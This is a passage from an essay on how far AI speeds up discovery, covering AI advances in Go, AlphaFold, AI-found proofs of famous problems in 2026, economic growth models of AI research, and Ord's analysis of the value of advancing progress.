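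*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves made by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. The study used a superhuman Go program to compare a player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after moves the program would have made, which required 58 billion hypothetical positions. Professionals made significantly better moves after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more moves that nobody had played before, and these new moves became associated with better play.

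The better Go moves that AI found had always been available, and people could play them once they had a reason to. One was an early invasion of the corner, at the point three lines in from each edge. Teachers had long told pupils to avoid it at that stage of the game, but professionals took it up within a couple of years of AlphaGo. Players seem to have stopped exploring some moves too soon because they were traditionally considered bad.

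The grading favours players who memorise the program's usual openings, but that matters little here. Such programs beat every human player, so the moves they choose are probably better. Centuries of full-time study had missed those moves, whether professionals later worked them out themselves or copied them.

How far the lesson extends beyond Go is less clear. Professional Go players only have to beat opponents who learned the same tradition, so a blind spot that everyone shares doesn't make them lose. Engineers discover their mistakes sooner, because a badly designed bridge can collapse. On the other hand, a Go player can try a new idea in an evening, whereas testing one in most sciences takes months and funding. If people overlooked good moves in Go, they have probably overlooked more in fields where experiments are slow and expensive.

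### Two hundred million proteins

By mid-2022, after half a century of work, structural biologists had deposited roughly 190,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank. That July, DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute published structures for over 200 million proteins, predicted by DeepMind's program AlphaFold. Laboratories were adding about 14,000 structures a year, and at that rate they would have needed about 14,000 years to reach 200 million.

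The comparison overstates AlphaFold's achievement. Many of the proteins are closely related, and the institute rated only about 35 per cent of the predictions highly accurate and another 45 per cent good enough for many purposes. AlphaFold also learned from structures that laboratories had already solved, so it couldn't have been built long before that work was done.

When biologists badly wanted the structure of a particular protein, they usually found it without AI after months or years of work, often in two competing laboratories. Hardly anybody would have spent a year on a typical protein among the 200 million whose structures AlphaFold predicted. AlphaFold therefore produced the important structures sooner and added a vast number that people would probably never have determined. Some research needs the whole collection, such as searching every known protein for those with a similar shape,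 and that research could have gone little further without AI.

### Four problems from the autumn of 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 major open problems. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow thought that his field, theoretical computer science, had made more progress in a day than in the previous three decades. Fortnow (2026) also noted in *Open No More* that AI had still solved under 10 per cent of the problems OpenAI gave it, so it must have attempted more than 3,700.

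The table lists the most famous problem that AI solved that autumn and three central ones from computer science.

| Problem | Posed | Settled in 2026 | First simpler version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | Proved, November | After five days, by Anthropic staff with AI |
| Unique Games Conjecture | 2002 | Proved, October | Within two weeks, by AI |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | 1999 | Refuted, October | Within two days, by computer scientists |
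| 3SUM hypothesis | 1990s | Refuted, October | In the first write-up, by two specialists |

The Riemann hypothesis concerns where one particular function equals zero, and it gives the tightest possible control over how many prime numbers there are up to a given size. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's model Claude. Alpöge describes the proof as a descendant of Sergei Stepanov's argument, which settles the corresponding question for polynomials instead of whole numbers. Stepanov's argument depends on how many times over a function is zero at the same point, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Alpöge steered the work towards a setting where a substitute might be built from a known operation called a theta lift. Claude then suggested chaining about √X of these lifts together when counting primes up to X. Alpöge had not expected this, and writes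 that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

The method therefore extended a human idea with known tools, but combined them in a way that astonished a specialist. Part of the method came from a rival company, OpenAI, whose October release contained an argument that Alpöge recognised as a simple form of Stepanov's. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) dates the first step to that release and the finished proof to 16 November, 41 days later.

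Alpöge published the proof only in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It ran to 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. Five days later a group at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, according to *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* by Rubinstein (2026), who checked both versions. People took longer to understand the proof. Rubinstein's guide for human readers had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still relied on thirteen statements that it did not prove. The number theorist who writes the blog Persiflage compared Alpöge to someone who had found a book containing a proof and taken it off the shelf. Persiflage (2026) concludes in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, "Now the work on RH can begin."

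Of the four results, OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is the best evidence that AI can do more than combine what people already knew. The conjecture is, roughly, that a certain problem of satisfying many constraints at once is extremely hard even to approximate poorly. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, had worked towards a proof for many years, and Aaronson (2026) quotes her first reactions to OpenAI's proof in *The Mathocalypse*. She found it horribly written, and said that it introduces a completely new code (a way of representing information with built-in redundancy) using a strange recursive construction. It used neither of the codes that specialists knew best, and she called it "alien craziness". She still suspected that a proof using a more natural code might exist.

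### Problems people thought they had settled

The other two results overturned things that most specialists believed. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a logical formula of a certain form. Trying every choice takes about 2^n steps. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog that Fortnow writes with Bill Gasarch, gives the running time of OpenAI's method as, in essence,

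2^(C × n × log log n / √(log n))

where C is a constant. As n grows, this exponent falls further and further behind n, so no fixed c will do.

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of n given whole numbers add up to zero. A clever method takes about n² steps, and specialists believed nobody could lower the exponent. An Anthropic model lowered it to 1.9992. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened the proof as they wrote it up.

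Two years earlier, Gasarch had drafted a post explaining why he believed both hypotheses and a similar one about shortest paths, all of which turned out to be false. He published it in November as part of Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). For each hypothesis, his first reason was that many people had looked for a faster method and failed, though he added that this was not mathematical evidence.

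So decades of failure by able people were poor evidence that there was nothing to find. The belief may also have delayed the discovery. Researchers had derived many other results from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and people have little reason to spend years attacking an assumption their work depends on.

People may have been capable of finding the refutation without AI. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within two days of OpenAI's announcement. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary, self-contained proof of 18 pages. They had used ChatGPT extensively but credited the main ideas to themselves, in a statement reproduced in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026). If an elementary proof needs only 18 pages, people could plausibly have found it years earlier. But Mazor and Pass already knew that the hypothesis was false and had several proofs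 to study, which made their own much easier to find.

AI found a great deal here that people had missed, but neither result gives anyone a useful new tool. On a billion numbers, an exponent of 1.9992 instead of 2 would save less than 2 per cent of the work, even with no extra overhead. OpenAI's method for 3-SAT just tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, as Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*. That number has over 39,000 digits, so no computer could hold such a formula.

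Mathematics can also show that a technique cannot be improved further. Since the 1960s computer scientists have looked for faster ways to multiply large tables of numbers called matrices. The time needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows as n^ω, and by 2026 they had lowered ω to about 2.37. Many expected it to reach 2. OpenAI's October release lowered ω to 9/4, and on 24 November the company proved that no method can do better. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, found the second result more shocking than the first, because he had expected proving any such lower limit to be almost as hard as proving P ≠ NP. Like Landauer's limit on erasing information, this limit applies to AI as well as people.

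### How long people would have taken

One way to estimate the wait is from the history of other conjectures. Bergal (2020), in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, describes how the research group AI Impacts listed the conjectures it could find on Wikipedia, with the dates when people posed and settled them. The share still open after t years closely followed

2^(−t/117)

so half of them remained open after 117 years. In the terms of the earlier table of waiting times, a conjecture had a chance of about 0.6 per cent a year of falling, and an average wait of 169 years.

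By that standard, the Riemann hypothesis did not stay open unusually long. It took 167 years to solve, and 37 per cent of conjectures would stay open at least that long. The curve also implies that a conjecture's age does not affect how much longer it will take to solve. If OpenAI's 372 problems had followed the curve, people would have solved about 42 of them in the next 20 years, 95 in the next 50 and 186 in the next 117.

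The curve could be wrong in either direction. Bergal points out that people may forget old conjectures that nobody solved, which would make the real waits longer than the curve suggests, and that very hard conjectures may become famous because they are hard, which would make the waits for ordinary ones shorter. There are also far more mathematicians now than a century ago. AI solved fewer than one in ten of the problems OpenAI gave it, and the ones it solved presumably include many of the easier ones, which people would have solved sooner too.

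Suppose instead that the number of mathematicians falls by 1 per cent a year for ever, as the population does in Jones's example, and that the yearly chance of solving each conjecture falls in proportion. The chances then add up to a finite total, so people would eventually solve only about 45 per cent of the conjectures. The other 55 per cent would never be solved, even though each was within human ability at the start.

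Forecasts made before the proofs give shorter waits. In July, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected somebody to prove the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s. A week before Alpöge's announcement, they expected a proof by about 2035. Mowshowitz cautions that many of them don't keep their forecasts up to date. They could also assume help from AI, so they would presumably have given later dates for people working alone.

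Gasarch has forecast three times when the Unique Games Conjecture would be proved. In 2006 he expected a proof by 2011, but none came. In 2016 he expected one by 2026. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, recalls thinking in January 2026 that it would take another 10 to 20 years. That seems reasonable for a proof found without AI, given that people had proved a substantial part of the conjecture in 2018, but his first forecast shows how easily specialists underestimate how long a proof will take.

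Specialists' comments on individual results suggest that, without AI, some would have been delayed far longer than others. In August 2026 three mathematicians had come very close to settling the three-dimensional case of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how few different distances a set of points can have. OpenAI's release settled the conjecture in every dimension from three upwards. Many of Aaronson's colleagues had been getting close to solving another of the problems, about the limits of simple quantum circuits. In such cases AI may have saved only a few years.

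At the other extreme is the Erdős–Turán conjecture on arithmetic progressions, which are evenly spaced runs of numbers such as 5, 11, 17, 23. The conjecture is that any set of whole numbers whose reciprocals add up to infinity contains such runs of every length. Thomas Bloom and Olof Sisask proved this for runs of three in 2020, and OpenAI later proved it for all lengths at once. Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, had thought that people might one day prove it for runs of four, but that longer runs were out of reach. Of the results he discussed, he thought people were least likely to have proved this one.

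The same post describes a case where the missing step was a different approach. Mathematicians wanted to know how many colours are needed to colour every point of the plane so that no two points one unit apart have the same colour. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey used a network of 1,581 points to show that four colours are not enough. OpenAI's proof ruled out five colours using a restricted kind of colouring that mathematicians had studied since at least 1981 but had never managed to turn into a result about all colourings. Gasarch had assumed that the proof relied on finding a bigger network. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a similar case among Erdős's problems, in which AI applied a branch of mathematics that no one had used successfully on the problem before. Within days, related techniques had solved other important problems.

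A system that has read almost everything probably has its greatest advantage in finding connections of this kind. Gasarch imagines that they might run out within ten years. AI would then have done all the mathematics that known techniques allow, and further progress would depend on new ideas. He jokes that people might by then have lost the ability to produce them. But he doubts that a problem AI leaves unsolved for ten years must need new techniques, because AI may never make every connection and companies may stop trying.

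P versus NP may be a problem of that kind. It asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, and it was still open in early December 2026. Fortnow believes it needs new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. But in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he also admits that in 2022 he failed to imagine AI finding any proofs within five years. Traders on prediction markets disagree with him, and after the Riemann proof they put the chance of an answer before 2028 at better than even, up from 5 per cent a week earlier.

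### Two companies with the same proof

OpenAI announced its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic published its own a day later. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that Claude found the core of the method on 16 October with no human input, and describes the two discoveries as independent and concurrent. On 23 November both companies proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) explains that they proved limits of different strengths, which suggests that the arguments were not identical.

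These two discoveries look like the double inventions of the nineteenth century, and they support the same modest conclusion, that no single inventor or company was necessary. If OpenAI had not existed, the world would have learned about a day later that the Exponential Time Hypothesis was false.

Matching results from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are much weaker evidence that the discoveries were inevitable. The models learned from largely the same human writing, by similar methods, and the two companies chose from the same list of famous problems. Edison and Swan were at least educated separately. The peoples of the Americas and Eurasia had been separated for more than 10,000 years, so the fact that both took up farming is better evidence of inevitability. Two models that share nearly all their sources would tend to agree even if a differently trained system would have reached a different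 result. They would also tend to miss the same things without anyone knowing.

AlphaGo Zero is a better test because it learned nothing from people. In 2017 DeepMind gave it only the rules of Go and had it play against itself. Within days it had rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that human players had developed over centuries. It later dropped some of them in favour of sequences no one knew. So an almost independent search converged on much of what people had found and then went beyond it. But Go has fixed rules and one goal, so this convergence may not extend to fields where researchers choose their own questions.

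To judge what people would have done without AI, we need cases where they were close to the same discovery, because even two completely independent AI systems can't show this. Several such cases turned up in 2026. Rumours of an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture were circulating by 11 September, and three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone result of their own, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026). Three days before those rumours, OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster posted progress he and Alpöge had made on related questions, following a programme started by two other mathematicians, according to Computational Complexity (2026).

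A case from biology is more contentious. In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 copies of Claude had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that scientists adapted to edit genes. CNN reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists could not read them.

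This is a multiple invention, by a person and by AI, if the two discoveries were independent, but not if information leaked from one to the other. The dispute hardly matters to whether humanity would have found the system without AI. If Mestre is right about the overlap, people had already found it, and AI brought it forward by at most the time the Copenhagen team needed to publish.

### When the test takes years

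Once the databases existed, finding the enzyme system took 21 hours, but its function was still unknown in early October. By contrast, Rubinstein's strictest check of the shortened Riemann proof, by six separate programs, took five hours. The burst of discoveries in mathematics is therefore a poor guide to what AI will do in fields that need physical tests.

Rentosertib is a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine, which specialises in finding drugs with AI, used AI both to choose the protein that the drug acts on and to design the molecule. This took about 18 months, and the first volunteers received the drug in late 2021. In a later trial, 71 patients took either rentosertib or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by 20 with the placebo. The result was encouraging, but the trial was far too small to win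 approval. On 9 September 2026 the company gave the drug to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large final test before a regulator decides whether to approve a drug. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well.

Testing in people will then have taken eight or nine years, compared with a year and a half for the discovery. Even if AI had designed the drug instantly, patients would get it only 18 months sooner. AI could save more time by choosing drugs that are less likely to fail, since a failed trial can send a company back to the start after years of work. But the disease worsens over months and years, so a trial has to last long enough to show that treated patients decline more slowly.

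## How much sooner AI would bring discoveries

AI shortened the search for rentosertib but not the years of testing that followed, so the time it saves depends on which parts of research it speeds up. Growth economists usually start with a simpler model that treats AI systems as extra researchers in the idea production function.

### A thousand years of research in one

Let S be the number of researchers, counting any AI that can do one person's research as one more. If λ is 1, solving the equation for the level of technology gives

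A(t)^β = A(0)^β + α × β × R(t)

where R(t) is cumulative research effort, the total of S over all the years up to t. Technology therefore depends only on how much research people and machines have done, however quickly they did it. If AI multiplied research effort by 1,000, a single year would contain a thousand years of research at today's level. In the earlier example with β at 3, technology would reach 3.1 times today's level in that one year instead of in a thousand.

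This assumes that a thousand researchers working side by side for a year achieve as much as one working for a thousand years. In practice, they duplicate some of one another's work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) allows for this by setting λ at 0.75, so that a thousandfold increase in effort speeds up research only 178-fold. With λ at 0.5, the speedup would be 32-fold. The loss might be smaller for AI, because Ekerdt and Wu attribute about half of the apparent loss to less able people becoming researchers as the profession grows, and additional copies of an AI would be no less able. But copies of one model may tend to have the same ideas.

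The simple version also assumes that researchers need nothing except their own thinking. Labour accounts for about 70 per cent of American research spending, and the rest pays for things like laboratories and materials. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore try a version in which research effort is

C^0.7 × P^0.3

where C is thinking and P is physical work and equipment. If AI multiplies C by 1,000 and P stays the same, the speed-up falls from 178-fold to 38-fold.

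Finally, some experiments take a fixed time. Suppose a project takes people ten years, of which they spend seven thinking and three waiting for an experiment to finish. If AI does the thinking a thousand times as fast, the project still takes just over three years. Even if the thinking took no time at all, the project would go only 3.3 times as fast.

### A century in a decade

MacAskill, a philosopher, and Moorhouse think AI will probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. If technology had advanced that fast from 1925, people would have walked on the Moon in 1929. They think this decade will begin soon after AI systems together contribute as much thinking to research as all human researchers do. In early 2025, they expected AI to reach that point within 20 years, and possibly much sooner.

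They first estimate how fast AI research effort would grow after that point. When they wrote, the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold each year, and the computing power available to run models was growing about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would multiply the number of AI researchers by 25 every year. In their conservative scenario, a shortage of electric power has stopped companies from increasing the computing power they use to train models, AI doesn't speed up its own improvement, and the other trends slow by about 30 per cent. AI research effort then grows fivefold a year.

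They next calculate how much research effort it would take to make a century of progress in a decade. They set β at 2.4 and assume that technology now improves by 1.25 per cent a year while the number of researchers grows by 4 per cent. To make progress ten times as fast, research effort must first jump 21.5-fold, because 21.5^0.75 is 10. Since ideas get harder to find, effort must then grow by 40 per cent a year to keep up the pace, which multiplies it by another 29 over the decade. Together, these increases bring effort to about 620 times today's level.

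| | Growth in research effort each year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | 4% | 1.5-fold |
| Needed for a century in a decade | About 2-fold | About 600-fold |
| AI, conservative scenario | 5-fold | 10 million-fold |
| AI, aggressive scenario | 25-fold | 100 trillion-fold |

MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that the conservative scenario would produce more than 300 years of progress in the decade.

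Their "century of progress" raises technology to about 3.5 times today's level. They assume that human researchers would reach that level in 100 years because their number would keep growing by 4 per cent a year, which is an optimistic assumption about progress without AI. In the same equation, a constant number of researchers would need about 620 years, and a number that shrank by 1 per cent a year, like Jones's shrinking population, would never reach it. If AI made this progress in a decade, it could therefore bring it 90 years sooner, about six centuries sooner, or achieve what people never would have, depending on how many researchers there would have been without AI.

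They also allow for physical work holding AI back by raising the requirement to a 10,000-fold increase in effort, still far below the ten million-fold increase in their conservative scenario. Researchers could reuse old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work planning the rest. People could move from desk work to laboratories, and robots could join them later. Overall progress also doesn't depend on the slowest field, so mathematics and computer science could make up for a lack of progress in particle physics.

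Their argument is weaker if AI researchers run out of things to do in parallel. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try an equation in which multiplying effort by a given factor adds only a fixed amount to the growth rate. A ten million-fold increase in effort then raises growth from 1.5 to 19.6 per cent a year, about 13 times as fast, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that with this equation "the case no longer seems clear".

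In *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas*, Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira (2024) used similar equations but found that AI would cause explosive growth only under particular and unlikely combinations of parameter values. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the paper mostly models AI that helps human researchers, and dismisses as science fiction AI that could replace them. They also say its calculations contain an error.

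### Weak links

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones argues that economies are limited by weak links, the tasks that stay slow however fast the others become. The space shuttle Challenger failed in a similar way in 1986. It broke apart because cold weather had stiffened a rubber seal, and making its other parts twice as good would not have saved it. Jones points out that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive. Computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert.

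Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, turn this into a formula. Suppose that some group of tasks accounts for a share s of the economy's costs, and that machines become infinitely productive at it. Total output is then multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. The gain is infinite if σ is 1 or more. If σ is below 1, every task is essential and the gain is limited.

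Software makes up about 2 per cent of the American economy, and with σ at 0.5, an infinite supply of it would raise output by only about 2 per cent. Jones and Tonetti also consider machines that are infinitely productive at cognitive work that makes up a third of the economy. Output would rise by 18 per cent with σ at 0.3, the value they prefer, and more than triple with σ at 0.75. According to the blog Conversable Economist (2026), cognitive work makes up half of the economy's inputs in the version of Jones's essay published in an economics journal in the summer, and the gain is still only 19 per cent.

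The history of computers is good evidence that σ is below 1. If computing could easily replace other inputs, companies would have spent a growing share of their money on it as its price collapsed. In his slides *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025), Jones shows that information technology's share of the economy has stayed at a few per cent.

Those calculations hold the set of automated tasks fixed. Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which new ideas improve machines, the machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. They consider two scenarios:

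- If machines keep improving as they have in American private business since 1950, economic growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13 per cent above the old trend, which puts it about six years ahead.
- If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth starts at 4.2 per cent, passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless people must always do some essential task.

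Physical limits would stop growth before income became infinite, so the equations no longer apply at that point. The figures are also preliminary. In the version Jones presented at Stanford in May, growth in the faster scenario reached 13 per cent by 2040.

The historical measurements behind both scenarios are uncertain. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate how automated each one was in past years. They call this a "heroic measurement". If automation in private business was half as fast as ChatGPT reported, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improved than workers falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

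Output, like average productivity, is a poor measure of discovery. Conversable Economist suggests that AI's benefits to health could matter more than its effect on growth. AI could therefore bring a great many discoveries while raising output only slightly.

We can apply the formula to research to estimate how much weak links would limit discovery. Suppose that thinking accounts for 70 per cent of the cost of research, as MacAskill and Moorhouse assume. With σ at 0.5, infinite thinking would multiply research effort by only 3.3, and with σ at 0.3 by only 1.7, until researchers got more laboratories and equipment. MacAskill and Moorhouse's version with physical inputs in effect sets σ at 1, so a ten million-fold increase in thinking would multiply research effort by about 79,000. The choice of σ matters far more here than any difference between their forecasts of AI's abilities. Jones and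 Tonetti's value of 0.3 describes whole industries, and a laboratory might be more or less able to substitute thinking for equipment.

### When machines could do the remaining tasks

Dominic Coey argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) that Jones and Tonetti's model contains nothing specific to AI. A new idea in the model improves machines at every task, whereas companies would concentrate on the tasks that hold them back. The model also can't represent AI that improves AI, because it treats all ideas alike. It counts AI as a kind of machine, though AI may be closer to digital workers whose numbers grow with investment. Its values for λ and β come from the past, but AI may change them by helping scientists avoid dead ends and combine earlier work.

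Coey admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model with them. The first suggestion also seems less damaging than it looks, since companies have always had a reason to work on their bottlenecks, and the historical data include whatever they achieved. The point about digital workers is stronger, because the number of workers in the model grows by 1 per cent a year and their scarcity holds output back.

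The Bayesian Investor blogger expects growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, more than twice the rate in Jones's faster scenario, and attributes nearly all of the difference to robots. The blogger expects robots to match a typical person at general physical work by about 2030, while Jones and Tonetti's slower scenario implies the 2040s or later. Once robots reach that level, the blogger argues, σ would hardly matter, because something other than human labour, such as energy, would limit growth.

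Jones and Tonetti agree that growth can explode once machines do every essential task. The sides disagree mainly about how soon that will happen. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks for decades, such as rewiring an old building and calming a patient with dementia through the night. The Bayesian Investor expects AI to do better than people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks the economy needs to grow.

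The record so far supports each side on different tasks. Within a few years, AI went from scoring poorly on hard science questions to producing famous proofs, much faster than a steady historical rate of automation would suggest. Automating physical work has been slower. Jones gives the example of self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after a 2005 race for them. The optimists' assumption already looks close to right for discoveries that need only reasoning, but how soon the others come depends heavily on robots that nobody has yet built in large numbers.

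### What has happened to AI research

AI research should be one of the first fields to speed up, since its experiments run on computers and its researchers build the tools they use. The most thorough measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on tasks with clear goals about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

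Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, on an index that combines many tests (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR's staff guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and they were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it.

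If the main estimate is right, Anthropic made about two years of progress in one year, so it has gained roughly a year so far. But outsiders can't fully check the estimate, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and may not apply to messier work. He also reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

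The evidence from Google DeepMind is mixed. In October 2026 the company reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. But The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, in an interview published on 29 November. His remark is weaker evidence than METR's study of internal data.

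Weak links could explain why faster coding has not sped up AI research more. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that other research tasks limit what faster coding can achieve, although some colleagues disagree. If researchers spend half their time coding and half on other work, and need both, instant code would at most double their output. That limit rises as AI takes over the other work too.

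### Medicine and energy

Even if AI research became many times faster, medicine might not speed up as much. In the ten-year project described earlier, people would spend seven years thinking and three years waiting. AI that thinks twice as fast as people would save 3.5 years. Doubling its speed again would save another 1.75 years, and the next doubling less than one. Each doubling saves less time than the one before, and none of them shortens the three years of waiting.

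Institutions can add to the wait. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention that American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the law requires 15 days' notice of such meetings. More research effort would not have shortened that delay, though a month is short compared with a normal drug trial.

Besides choosing drugs that are less likely to fail, AI might predict their effects so well that regulators accept smaller trials. Energy has different bottlenecks, because a better power station saves no fuel until it is built, and building it takes materials, a site and a grid connection. Robots could speed up construction, but MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a fairly gradual start because people would have to help build the first capable robots.

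Fast fields can make up for slow ones in average progress, but a particular invention may need parts from both. A fusion plant might need better algorithms to control it and new materials for its walls. If the algorithms are ready in a month but testing the materials takes ten years, the plant will still be ten years away.

The table below is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes people would need 50 years to make each kind of discovery without AI, and divides that time between thinking and physical work. On the fast assumption, AI does the thinking 100 times as fast as people, experiments go five times as fast and construction goes twice as fast. On the slow assumption, AI does the thinking only twice as fast, roughly the speed-up METR estimated for AI research, and physical work takes as long as it would without AI. If people would have needed 500 years, AI would save ten times as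 many years.

| Kind of discovery | Time without AI | Years gained, fast assumption | Years gained, slow assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure reasoning, such as a proof | 50 years of thinking | About 50 | 25 |
| Laboratory work, such as a drug | 20 years of thinking, 30 of experiments | About 44 | 10 |
| Large construction, such as a new kind of power station | 10 years of thinking, 40 of building | About 30 | 5 |

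## What speeding up AI is worth in each case

A drug that arrives 44 years early helps everyone who needs it during those 44 years. After that, people have the same drug they would have had anyway. To judge what the speedup is worth, we have to compare the whole future with early discoveries to the one where they come later or never.

### Moving everything forward by a year

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord draws the future as a curve. Its height at any moment shows how good that moment is for humanity, in units of value per year, and the area under it is the total value of the future. The method works with many views about what is valuable, as long as they let us add up value across different times. Ord gives a year in the far future the same weight as an equally good year now.

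Imagine that all progress, moral and political as well as technological, gets d years ahead of where it would have been. Three areas determine what difference this makes:

- A is the value of the next d years, about v(now) × d, where v(now) is today's level.
- B is the value of all the time from then until humanity's original end.
- C is the value of a further d years if humanity had carried on, about v(end) × d.

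Without the advance, humanity gets A + B. The advance skips A. If humanity's end has a fixed date, there is then time for C, and the future improves by

C − A ≈ [v(end) − v(now)] × d

A year's advance therefore swaps a year at today's level for a year at the final level. But if the end also comes d years sooner, there is no time for C, and the only change is the loss of A:

−A ≈ −v(now) × d

The end would move in this way if, for example, some future invention were certain to destroy humanity soon after anyone made it. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord compares advancing progress in such a case to skipping an early song on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer.

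A dying Sun or an asteroid would end humanity on a date that doesn't depend on how fast we progress. War, exhausted resources or decaying institutions might end it sooner if progress were faster. Ord doesn't judge which kind of ending is more likely. He concludes that nobody yet knows whether advancing all progress is good, and he stresses that he isn't calling it bad.

If the probability of a fixed end is f, the average gain from a year's advance is f × v(end) − v(now). A 1 per cent chance of a fixed end is therefore enough to break even if the final level is 100 times today's. Ord considers this a promising way to defend progress, but it works only if the last years are good. A civilisation that had long been declining might end at a level no higher than ours.

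### Can faster progress make the future safer?

The blogger irrationalitycommunity argues in *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* that we should act as if the date of humanity's end were fixed. A civilisation that destroys itself probably never spread far beyond one planet and probably governed itself badly, so most of the value lies in futures where humanity survives until something external ends it. The blogger admits that the argument could fail if self-destruction were, say, 15 times as likely and the other futures only 10 times as valuable. But that example compares the total value of each future, which Ord's formulas don't use. Under those formulas, if the odds of self-destruction are 15 to 1, a uniform advance is worthwhile when the final year of a future with a fixed end is more than 16 times as good as this year.

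A more serious reply is that progress affects how long humanity survives. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) analyses two kinds of danger, which Goff (2025) explains. A state risk lasts as long as the world stays at a certain level of technology. A transition risk comes from inventing something new and disappears once the invention is established.

Faster progress reduces state risk because the world spends less time at each dangerous level. If it takes 200 years to get past a level with a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of catastrophe, the total risk is 18 per cent. At twice the speed it takes 100 years, and the risk is under 10 per cent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also expect richer societies to give up more for safety, so faster growth would bring low risk sooner.

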